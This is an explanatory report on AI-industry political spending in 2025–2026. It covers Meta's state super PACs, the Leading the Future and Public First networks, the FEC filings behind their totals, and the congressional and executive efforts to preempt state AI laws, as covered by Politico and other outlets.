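# Politico's 2025 coverage of AI super PACs and AI lobbying

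## What did Politico report in 2025 about AI money in politics?

In 2025, companies and investors in artificial intelligence began organising money for American elections. Some funded committees to elect candidates who favour light regulation, while other donors funded committees for those who want stricter safeguards. The two camps fought over whether the federal government should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Politico, a politics and policy news company, covered this money for readers who were often involved in the dispute.

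John Harris and Jim VandeHei left The Washington Post to start Politico in 2007, with backing from the banker and media executive Robert Allbritton. The German publisher Axel Springer bought it in 2021 for more than $1 billion. Its best-known product is Playbook, an early-morning email newsletter on Washington politics that had more than 100,000 readers by 2016. Columbia Journalism Review described it as a daily collection of "scooplets and analysis" and said that most people in Washington read it with their coffee. Such newsletters serve congressional staff, journalists and lobbyists. *How the Beltway Media Machine Works*, in The American Mind, points out that this circle is so small that Playbook prints a birthday list every morning. Another Politico newsletter, Influence, focuses on lobbying and is most useful to lobbyists and people who follow their work.

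This account of Politico's stories is based on other outlets' descriptions, which show that Politico ran a story and roughly what was in it. They don't show which edition of Playbook or Influence carried an item, how long it was, or who sponsored the newsletter that morning. They also omit anything in the two newsletters that no other outlet picked up. That may be a good deal, since other newsrooms have little reason to repeat a short item about a lobbyist's new client.

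### The terms

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. Unlike traditional PACs, super PACs may not give money to candidates or coordinate with campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Their election spending, typically on advertising and direct mail, is called independent expenditure because no campaign helps plan it. California's rules show why large donors like super PACs. An individual may give a state legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, but the state does not limit independent expenditures, according to Johnson and Kimelman's *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

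Super PACs that work on federal elections report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and outsiders can follow the money only because of these filings. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported from one filing that Leading the Future, the industry-backed network launched in August 2025, had transferred $10 million to each of two affiliated committees and still held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026. Committees that spend only on state races file under state rules instead, so an FEC search will miss them.

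A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues and, within limits, on elections, usually without naming its donors. One such group, Public First Action, advocates AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. Axios reported that it received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws on a subject with or without replacing them with federal rules. For an AI company facing bills in dozens of states, a single preemptive statute would settle many disputes at once. Until one passes, the company has to deal with state legislators, and Meta decided to try to influence who gets elected to state legislatures.

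### Meta's super PAC in California

In late August 2025, Politico reported that Meta would start a California super PAC, called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, to support state candidates friendly to the technology industry, especially those who favored light regulation of AI. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* credited Politico with the story. The planned budget was tens of millions of dollars, though Meta gave no exact figure. Politico expected Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, and Greg Maurer, another Meta policy executive, to lead the committee.

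Rice gave the reason in a statement, saying that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and put California's lead in technology at risk. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* reported that state legislators had introduced more than 50 AI-related bills that year. Meta told the outlet that it would back candidates of either party.

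The committee's platform went beyond AI. Fox Business reported that it supported AI progress, American leadership in technology, and letting parents decide about their children's safety online. Children's online safety is an old regulatory problem for Meta, whose page about political engagement advocates laws that would make app stores verify ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Apple and Google run the main app stores. The super PAC's spending might therefore be meant to influence AI policy or to move a legal duty from Meta to its competitors, and the disclosure forms will not show which.

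Critics focused on who controlled the money. Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg Gets a Personal Political Piggy Bank With Meta Super Pac* quoted The Verge, whose campaign-finance experts thought it extremely rare for a company to create its own super PAC, and even rarer for a company controlled by one person. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through its ownership structure. The Decoder's *Meta forms super PAC in California to push AI policies* summarized an argument by Rick Hasen of UCLA that the arrangement could turn corporate wealth into political power and give Meta an outsized advantage over its competitors. Meta's promise to ignore party labels does not meet this objection, because a bipartisan committee can still serve one firm.

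Governor Gavin Newsom's office responded more mildly, telling Fox Business that the governor took a balanced approach, with "appropriate guardrails to protect the public", and that California had not become a centre of innovation by rejecting new technology. Newsom could not run for governor again in 2026, and the super PAC was mostly going to target other people.

Politico and The Verge probably both had the news early. Engadget credited Politico, while Gizmodo and The Decoder credited The Verge. Fox Business quoted a Meta spokesperson directly, and the sentence about Sacramento appears word for word in Engadget, Fox Business and Gizmodo, so Meta was evidently giving the same prepared statement to several newsrooms. According to Engadget, Politico's reporting included the names of the likely leaders, which neither Gizmodo nor Fox Business had. The Verge's own contribution was the argument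 about Zuckerberg's control.

Other newsrooms broke the larger stories. The Wall Street Journal first reported the launch of Leading the Future, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) credited it in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Politico did not uncover everything its readers learned about AI money in August 2025.

Later in 2025 Meta announced a second super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, to work on state races outside California. Quartz reported that it would be led by Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, and Brian Baker, a Republican strategist whom Zuckerberg had hired before the 2024 election to mend relations with the party. In 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections, its largest political effort to date. By then Meta had four committees. According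 to The Decoder's summary of the Times story, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, the two new ones were split by party, with Forge the Future Project supporting Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow supporting Democrats. The first money went to Republican candidates in Texas, where Meta was building three AI data centres, and to at least four legislative races in Illinois.

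Meta confirms the four names and describes the groups as Section 527 organisations, after the part of the tax code that covers political committees. It probably chose state races because state legislatures were passing AI bills and a few million dollars can have a large effect there. Meta also notes that the law forbids corporations to donate to federal candidates, but that ban does not explain the choice, because corporations may fund super PACs in federal elections too.

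The effect of Meta's spending alone in California is hard to measure. Johnson and Kimelman calculated that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups spending on the state's 2026 legislative races. After the vote, Wolffe (2026) reported in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* that the industry had spent at least $50 million and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats. These totals include Uber and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, among others, and the industry cared about data centres as well as AI rules. The wins are also weaker evidence of the spending's influence because most of them came in safe Democratic districts, according to political analysts quoted in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*.

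### The 2023 report on AI fellows in Congress

Politico had covered money on the other side of the argument in October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create.

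*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drawing up plans to license AI systems, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Critics in Politico's coverage feared that the fellowship programme would steer Congress towards the technology's long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind companies now.

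Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said the government lacked technical expertise and the fellowship supplied it. Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows but, by his account, had not interfered. He said Horizon took no policy positions, let host offices direct the fellows' work, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes.

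This is a fair reply to the charge that a foundation was dictating bills, but a weaker one to the charge of influence, because a funder that pays for AI specialists and helps set up the body that selects them affects which concerns get a hearing without instructing anybody. There is still little evidence about what the fellows did. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks had introduced a bill on chip exports after hosting a fellow. His office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. A source close to Horizon said that the fellows disagreed among themselves about export controls, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

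The two Politico stories describe different kinds of influence. Meta announced its super PAC and said what it wanted from candidates. Horizon's fellows worked inside the offices that write laws, and Horizon denied seeking anything in particular. Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, also had ties to the AI industry through a $30 million commitment it made to OpenAI in 2017, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted.

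Other outlets kept returning to the 2023 story, and their descriptions of it differed from the original. Daily Caller News Foundation turned it into a story about a left-wing billionaire's network. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, recalled it as a report about fellows in Democratic Senate offices, although Rounds and Young are Republicans, and Washington Examiner later counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Second-hand descriptions of Politico's work therefore deserve some caution. Tani also reported that a series of critical Politico stories had bothered Open Philanthropy, which by the end of 2025 had hired more political communications staff and renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

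### Sponsors and owners

Politico takes money from some of the companies in these stories. Companies and advocacy groups pay to put their names at the top of its newsletters and their messages among the items. In 2017, a week of Playbook cost a sponsor between $50,000 and $60,000. Technology companies have long been the biggest buyers of these ads. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber accounted for about 55% of sponsorship spending across Washington's biggest newsletters, including Politico's and Axios's, according to a consultancy's figures in Axios' *Big Tech spends millions on ads to sway D.C. leaders* (2021). Facebook had sponsored at least one such newsletter every weekday for more than a month before one of Zuckerberg's appearances in Congress, according to Campaign for Accountability's *Facebook Targets Washington Crowd Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony*.

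The practice continued while Meta was spending on elections. The Media Tracker's *Tech's Playbook* recorded that in March 2026 Meta was sponsoring both Playbook and its afternoon edition to promote Instagram's accounts for teenagers. According to The American Mind, Anthropic also sponsored Playbook that month. Meta funded committees that opposed strict AI rules, while Anthropic gave to a group that favoured safeguards, so any influence on Politico's coverage would have come from both sides.

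The American Mind, a conservative opinion journal, quoted an anonymous reporter with years in this part of the press who said that financial dependence on advertising "inevitably spills into the newsroom" and aligns it with corporate priorities. Advertising departments reply that a firewall keeps journalists unaware of business decisions. The American Mind essay names no Politico story that a sponsor altered. In one documented case, Politico reported unfavorable news about a sponsor's parent company despite the advertising. The New World's *Politico's rather awkward sponsor* made fun of the British edition of Playbook for carrying Instagram's claims about protecting teenagers on the morning it reported that a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and Google liable for addictive design. A single case cannot rule out quieter effects, such as stories that nobody assigns.

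The other possible conflict is that Politico's owner, Axel Springer, earns money from OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future. In December 2023, Axel Springer agreed to let ChatGPT show summaries of articles from Politico and its other publications, including paid articles, and to let OpenAI train models on its journalism, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023). The Decoder (2023) reported that the Financial Times put the deal's value at tens of millions of euros a year.

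The conflict of interest is more direct if OpenAI itself funds the network. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the head of the network's nonprofit arm named OpenAI as one of four funders of his project, while a spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received OpenAI money. If the nonprofit's head is right, Politico has been covering a political operation partly funded by one of its owner's business partners. Otherwise, the link is through Brockman's personal politics and is fairly remote.

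## Who set up the AI super PACs, and how much money did they have?

Greg Brockman was one of five backers who launched Leading the Future on 25 August 2025. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025) lists the others as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway, and Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. Brockman's wife Anna later gave as much as he did. Conway owned stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic later helped fund the network's main opponent.

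The network has one leader from each party. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and now heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that has worked for most of the Republican leadership in Congress. The firm has raised over $2 billion online for its clients since 2009, according to the launch announcement, published by Albany CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo.

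Leading the Future planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. It would support friendly candidates of either party in state and federal races, and oppose policies that slowed innovation, helped China overtake the United States in AI or delayed the technology's benefits. Moffatt and Vlasto told The Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI and create a patchwork of regulation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Transformer objected that the network could use these aims to justify opposing any AI rule. The network more specifically demands a "national regulatory framework", which the Washington news site NOTUS (2026) calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. A national framework could contain strict rules, but the network did not campaign for any.

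### How the network divides the work

The central super PAC collects the large gifts and passes money on to two affiliates in equal shares. On 15 December 2025 it sent $5 million to Think Big, which works in Democratic contests, and $5 million to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It did the same on 24 February 2026. Axios found two more transfers, of $10 million each, in the super PAC's mid-year filing, which brought each affiliate's total to $20 million. By early June 2026 the central super PAC had made no independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

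This arrangement lets the same donors appear under one name in a Democratic primary and another in a Republican primary. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks industry money in elections, says the layers obscure where the money came from. This is only partly true of the super PACs, because their transfers are on the public record. A reporter can trace them in a few minutes, though a television viewer who sees a Think Big advertisement will not.

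The complaint applies more strongly to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Such a nonprofit can run "issue ads" that criticise a named candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if the ads avoid phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to report its total fundraising to the Internal Revenue Service once a year. FEC records therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether OpenAI funded Build American AI.

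In March 2026, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee that works on state elections. In October, another super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a group of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry funded in the 2024 elections. The two have people in common. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto was its spokesman. Chris Lehane was behind much of the political work of Coinbase, a crypto exchange that was also a major Fairshake donor, and later became OpenAI's head of global affairs. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in early conversations about shaping AI policy in the industry's favour.

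Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024, by Transformer's count. A news article that Rep. Lieu's office (2026) republished gives $200 million, which may include money that moved between Fairshake's own committees. Some of the spending supported friendly candidates, but other industries noticed the attacks, which included $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and a campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, both of whom lost. Many of the advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency. One called a candidate a liar and a bully and falsely suggested the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies.

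No industry can afford to attack every legislator who might vote for a rule it dislikes, but spending heavily to defeat one in public can make hundreds of others somewhat more cautious. They have to consider the chance of being next, and many will decide that an AI or crypto bill isn't worth risking their career. The advertisements are aimed mainly at these other legislators, so they don't need to win an argument about the technology. A person familiar with Fairshake's approach told The New Yorker that "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Unspent money can also influence legislators. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that wants stricter campaign-finance rules, wrote that no industry had so openly used its war chest as a "looming threat (or reward)".

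It is harder to say how well this worked. Fairshake won almost all its races, but it chose them itself and could pick likely winners. Brown, a Democrat, was running in a state that Donald Trump carried easily the same day, and Porter faced a strong candidate in Adam Schiff. Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a price pegged to a currency such as the dollar. That is better evidence, though legislators may have had other reasons to vote for the bill.

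Punishing politicians can also drive away donors. Conway had given Fairshake $500,000, but he broke with it in an angry email over its attack on Brown, which came just before a planned meeting with Schumer about crypto legislation. Sludge (2025), an investigative outlet on money in politics, reported the break when Conway joined the same investors in Leading the Future, to which he also gave $500,000.

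### What the totals mean

Leading the Future announced more than $100 million at its launch. The network works partly by frightening people, which gives it a reason to announce large numbers. On launch day its super PAC had received $25.1 million, according to its later filing with the FEC (2026): $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $100,000 from Perplexity, both dated 22 August. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. That brought contributions for the year to $50.1 million, and bank interest raised the total to $50.3 million.

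The filing lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, then $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The committee entered the firm's gift once and then attributed it to the two partners, so adding up every line counts the same $25 million twice.

In January 2026 the network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. Both figures included its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits as well as the central committee. Outsiders can check only part of these totals, using the FEC's (2026) year-end table of super PACs and the committees' own filings.

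| Committee | From outside the network, 2025 | Cash on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50.3 million | $39.3 million |
| Think Big | $0.5 million (Conway) | $5.4 million |
| American Mission | $0.25 million (Lonsdale's company) | $5.0 million |
| Together | $51.1 million | $49.6 million |

News reports gave different figures for the network's cash, but they didn't contradict one another because they counted different groups. The central committee had $39.3 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gave $49.6 million for the three super PACs combined. The network's own figure of $70 million must include about $20 million more that Build American AI or some other body held and did not report to the FEC. NOTUS was probably mistaken when it wrote that the super PAC had given $5 million each to its two affiliates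 and to Build American AI, because the filing shows only $500,000 for Build American AI, the nonprofit.

The $125 million is harder to explain. If the network had received that much and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million by the end of December. The three super PACs had spent about $1.4 million between them, excluding transfers to one another. Build American AI and any sister nonprofits would therefore have had to spend more than $53 million in about four months, but the campaign Build American AI announced that autumn was for $10 million.

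Pledges are a more likely explanation. Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, according to the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter, and the network may have already counted some or all of that gift in 2025. Its later claims fit this explanation. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April the network was claiming more than $140 million, about $15 million more than in January, though the firm alone had given $25 million in between.

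In January, the $125 million figure was a claim about how much Leading the Future had raised. In February, Birnbaum wrote in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group planned to spend that amount in 2026.

The documented total never came near that amount. Citation Needed lists $75.1 million in contributions to the central super PAC for the whole election cycle, the same amount it had received by mid-February 2026, so apparently no other large donor came forward after that. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million for the network, but this seems to count the first $5 million that Leading the Future sent to Think Big as new money. Without it, the total is just under $76 million, of which the network's super PACs spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures. For comparison, Fairshake had $191 million in the bank at the end of 2025, nearly four times as much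 as the three AI super PACs.

### The White House's objection

The plan to support both parties angered the Trump administration. In October 2025 NBC News reported that Leading the Future had launched without consulting the White House, and that officials there thought it could help Democrats win back seats in Congress. One official objected to a group run by Schumer's "acolytes", presumably meaning Vlasto, and said donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

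The quarrel was about party and had little to do with AI policy. When the group launched, The Wall Street Journal reported that its position would mostly match that of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks later backed a separate nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that Innovation Council Action had stayed out of the 2026 primaries and that a super PAC with a similar name seemed to have folded. A spokesperson replied that the group had never been tied to that PAC and that earlier reports about its spending were still accurate.

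The warning did not deter Andreessen Horowitz, which gave a second $25 million four months later. It may have deterred others, since the central super PAC recorded no large new donor after NBC's report, but people decline to give for many reasons and rarely say why.

### Public First

Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, launched Public First in November 2025 with a goal of $50 million. The group is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name. They presented it as a response to the industry's $100 million, according to a news summary from the Institute for Family Studies.

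They argue that AI is too powerful to leave to the companies that build it. In the launch statement, Stewart called for "meaningful oversight" and Carson spoke of risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that they want AI companies to disclose more to the public, and that they support export controls on advanced chips and regulation of AI's most serious risks. They oppose preempting state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them.

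Carson also thought Fairshake's method would fail with AI. He told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI, so its backers can't hope to "co-opt a complacent public". Most voters cared little about cryptocurrency, so legislators lost little by giving way on it. The commentator danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a fight between two rich super PACs would itself draw attention to AI, which would push politicians towards what voters want and away from what donors want. This is plausible if the campaigns are about AI, but most of Fairshake's advertisements weren't about crypto, and an AI network could also run advertisements about other issues.

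Public First is structured like its opponent. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Carson leads, supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which Stewart leads, supports Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, is bipartisan and passes money to the other two. Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, raises most of the money, so it matters much more than Build American AI does in the rival network. It says it has raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), published at the end of June.

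FEC filings are a poor guide to the size of Public First's network. At the end of June 2026, the Public First super PAC had about $494,000 in cash, less than a sixtieth of what Leading the Future held. It had raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed nearly all of it on. But Transformer found that Public First's network spent more than $13 million in the primaries, compared with more than $22 million for Leading the Future's.

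Much of that $3.4 million came from executives and employees of Anthropic, Axios reported. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that the group cannot use them to influence the election of any candidate, so the headline on Birnbaum's story was wrong that the company had pledged the money to candidates. The restriction has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other money on elections.

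Critics object that Public First, too, depends on an AI company. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and mentions a suspicion that the company wants rules that would suit its own business. Rules on safety plans and incident reports would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, but they would be easier to meet for a company that already publishes such plans than for one that has to start. By Public First Action's own figures, Anthropic's $20 million was at most a quarter of what the nonprofit had raised by the end of June, so the dependence is smaller than the critics suggest.

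Nobody outside the group knows who gave most of the rest. In April, Axios could identify only one donor to the nonprofit, Anthropic. Leading the Future's filings name the donors of about $51 million of the $125 million it claimed for 2025. The sources of up to $60 million of Public First Action's money were still unknown at the end of June.

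## How did the industry try to block state AI laws in 2025?

Technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but Congress refused twice in 2025. The first attempt began before Leading the Future existed. In May, the House passed President Trump's tax-and-spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

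### The moratorium in the budget bill

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the House's ban on state AI laws as a condition on federal money so that it could qualify for a budget bill. A budget bill needs only 50 Senate votes, rather than the 60 most bills need to overcome a filibuster, but its provisions must directly affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws does not. Under Cruz's version, a state could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years, The Texas Tribune reported.

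Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a loophole in the text also put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk. Split evenly, that is $840 million a state, compared with $10 million a state from the $500 million at stake under Cruz's narrower reading. Many states could have given up $10 million to keep their laws, but few could have afforded to lose $840 million.

Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were especially firm opponents of the moratorium. These four and all 47 Democrats had just enough votes to remove it. Blackburn then negotiated a weaker version with Cruz, which cut the moratorium from ten years to five. Advocacy groups argued that this version had a loophole too, and that her state, Tennessee, would lose its AI protections for children and artists. She backed out of the deal and joined Cantwell and the Massachusetts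 Democrat Ed Markey in trying to remove the moratorium, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove Cruz's provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it, and Cruz himself voted in favor. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) mistakenly describes the vote as the defeat of an amendment by Cruz. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was among Republicans, because its supporters had nothing to gain by defending the provision once it was certain to lose. Cruz was promoting it again within three months.

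### Politico's summit and the defence bill

He did so at Politico's AI and Tech Summit on 16 September, saying the moratorium was "not at all dead". *State AI law moratorium proposal ‘not at all dead’* (Whitford, 2025) reported the remark that day. Politico, which hosted the summit, also covered the remark in an article by Anthony Adragna whose headline said the moratorium would return, according to a footnote in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026).

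Two other federal officials joined Cruz in criticising state AI rules at the summit. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the federal government did not want California setting rules for the whole country, and Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, also criticised the state's AI regulations, according to Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). Cruz's committee left the moratorium out of its summary of his appearances that week and instead featured his SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies ask regulators to waive or modify existing rules.

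The second attempt came in November, through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this act every year, so legislators often try to attach measures to it that might fail alone. On 17 November, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding AI preemption to the act, and Trump endorsed the idea the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Politico reported that the leaders might combine preemption with rules on children's online safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*. This would have answered one of the objections that had sunk the deal with Blackburn.

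Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, supported the effort with a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national rule. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, confirmed that the group would accept preemption without any new federal consumer protections for AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report.

Markey and Warren (2025) asked fellow Senate Democrats on 20 November to oppose any defence bill that contained the moratorium, telling them that they had "direct control" over whether it became law. The threat was credible because the defence bill, unlike the budget bill, needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Some Republicans also disliked the proposal. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on 1 December that congressional leaders would not let the dispute sink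 the defence bill. Attaching the moratorium to a bill that had to pass could work only if its opponents gave way, but its sponsors gave way instead. The next day Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said preemption's supporters were "looking at other places" (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

### What the executive order could do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The White House had floated a version in November and held it back while Congress considered the defence bill.

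The executive order told federal agencies to use the powers they already had, but it could not cancel state laws. It gave the Justice Department no new powers and made state laws no easier to challenge in court, according to IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*. The attorney general had to form a task force solely to sue over state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, from the same programme that Cantwell had warned about in June. The order also called for federal legislation that would forbid conflicting state laws while protecting children and copyright, according to *AI Executive Order Presentation* (Sehgal, 2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature.

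The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, its main legal arguments are that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempt it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) calls preemption claims uncertain because there is no federal AI framework for state laws to interfere with. The administration had weakened its own case for preemption by keeping federal rules to a minimum.

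The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, a broad 2024 law, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving notice to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the replacement, but Colorado's legislature had already amended the law once.

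### The arguments on each side

The industry's main argument was that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would favour companies large enough to afford the lawyers. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association said after the July vote that startups would have to "navigate a chaotic patchwork of state laws". According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislatures, state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but only a small fraction would have imposed broad duties on developers, and most of the new laws dealt with narrower matters such as deepfakes and fraud. The total number of bills is therefore a poor measure of the patchwork, though it was a real prospect for developers of the largest models, with California's law passed and New York's awaiting the governor's signature.

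Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the state's AI bill, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was a poor long-term outcome. But he told Tech Brew that state legislators had worked together to keep their laws fairly uniform, and that states should act if Congress wasn't solving the problem. He saw the campaign in Washington as a push "to ban states from doing anything" while everyone waited for Congress.

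The other argument was about China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta backs, said that a state-by-state system would slow the United States down in the race to lead in AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributes the gap partly to Europe's heavier regulation of the internet and partly to the shale boom. The comparison doesn't show much about state laws, since American technology companies grew under fifty state governments.

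The two arguments also support different policies. A strict national law would fix inconsistency as well as a lenient one, but it would slow companies down more than a few strict state laws would. Leamer's position fits the second argument, that rules slow companies down, better than the first. He thought companies could move fast and settle problems in court, because existing laws on fraud and product liability could deal with harms after they happened. This view is consistent, but product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so his alternative would work only if a preemption statute left that law in place.

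The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, S&P Global (2025) reported. Part of that sum is lower procurement costs, and the rest is extra tax revenue from a productivity boom that the association expects AI to bring. The estimate therefore relies on an assumption about how much state laws would hold AI back, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

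Opponents mainly objected that there was nothing to replace the state laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied against the moratorium, said that new problems could appear over ten years in areas such as employment and online safety, and that states needed to be able to respond. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that blocking state laws without federal action amounted to choosing innovation over everything else. A moratorium would also have removed much of the industry's reason to agree to federal rules later. The issue was awkward for Republicans. John Cornyn of Texas worried about the moratorium's effect on his state's new AI law, and also doubted that federal regulation could keep up with the technology.

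### Why the coalitions crossed party lines

Several Republican states had their own AI laws to protect. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, signed a broad one while Cruz, a Texas senator, was already trying to penalise states for having them. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the plan "federal overreach" and said that the state would be unable to enforce its rules against AI-generated child pornography. Blackburn had a similar reason to object because of Tennessee's protections. Governors and attorneys general of both parties, whose own powers were at stake, also objected.

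Many conservatives also distrusted large technology companies, and some feared the technology itself. Hawley promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to get the moratorium out of the bill, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene spoke against it in the House. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements on Newsmax and Fox News streaming to remind conservative viewers that their own politicians, including Cruz, had warned about AI. Republicans could present their opposition to preemption as loyalty to states' rights, which made it easier to defy the president.

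Democrats disagreed less among themselves because the 2025 proposals offered no federal protections in exchange for preempting state laws. Some were willing to discuss preemption once a bill included rules for developers.

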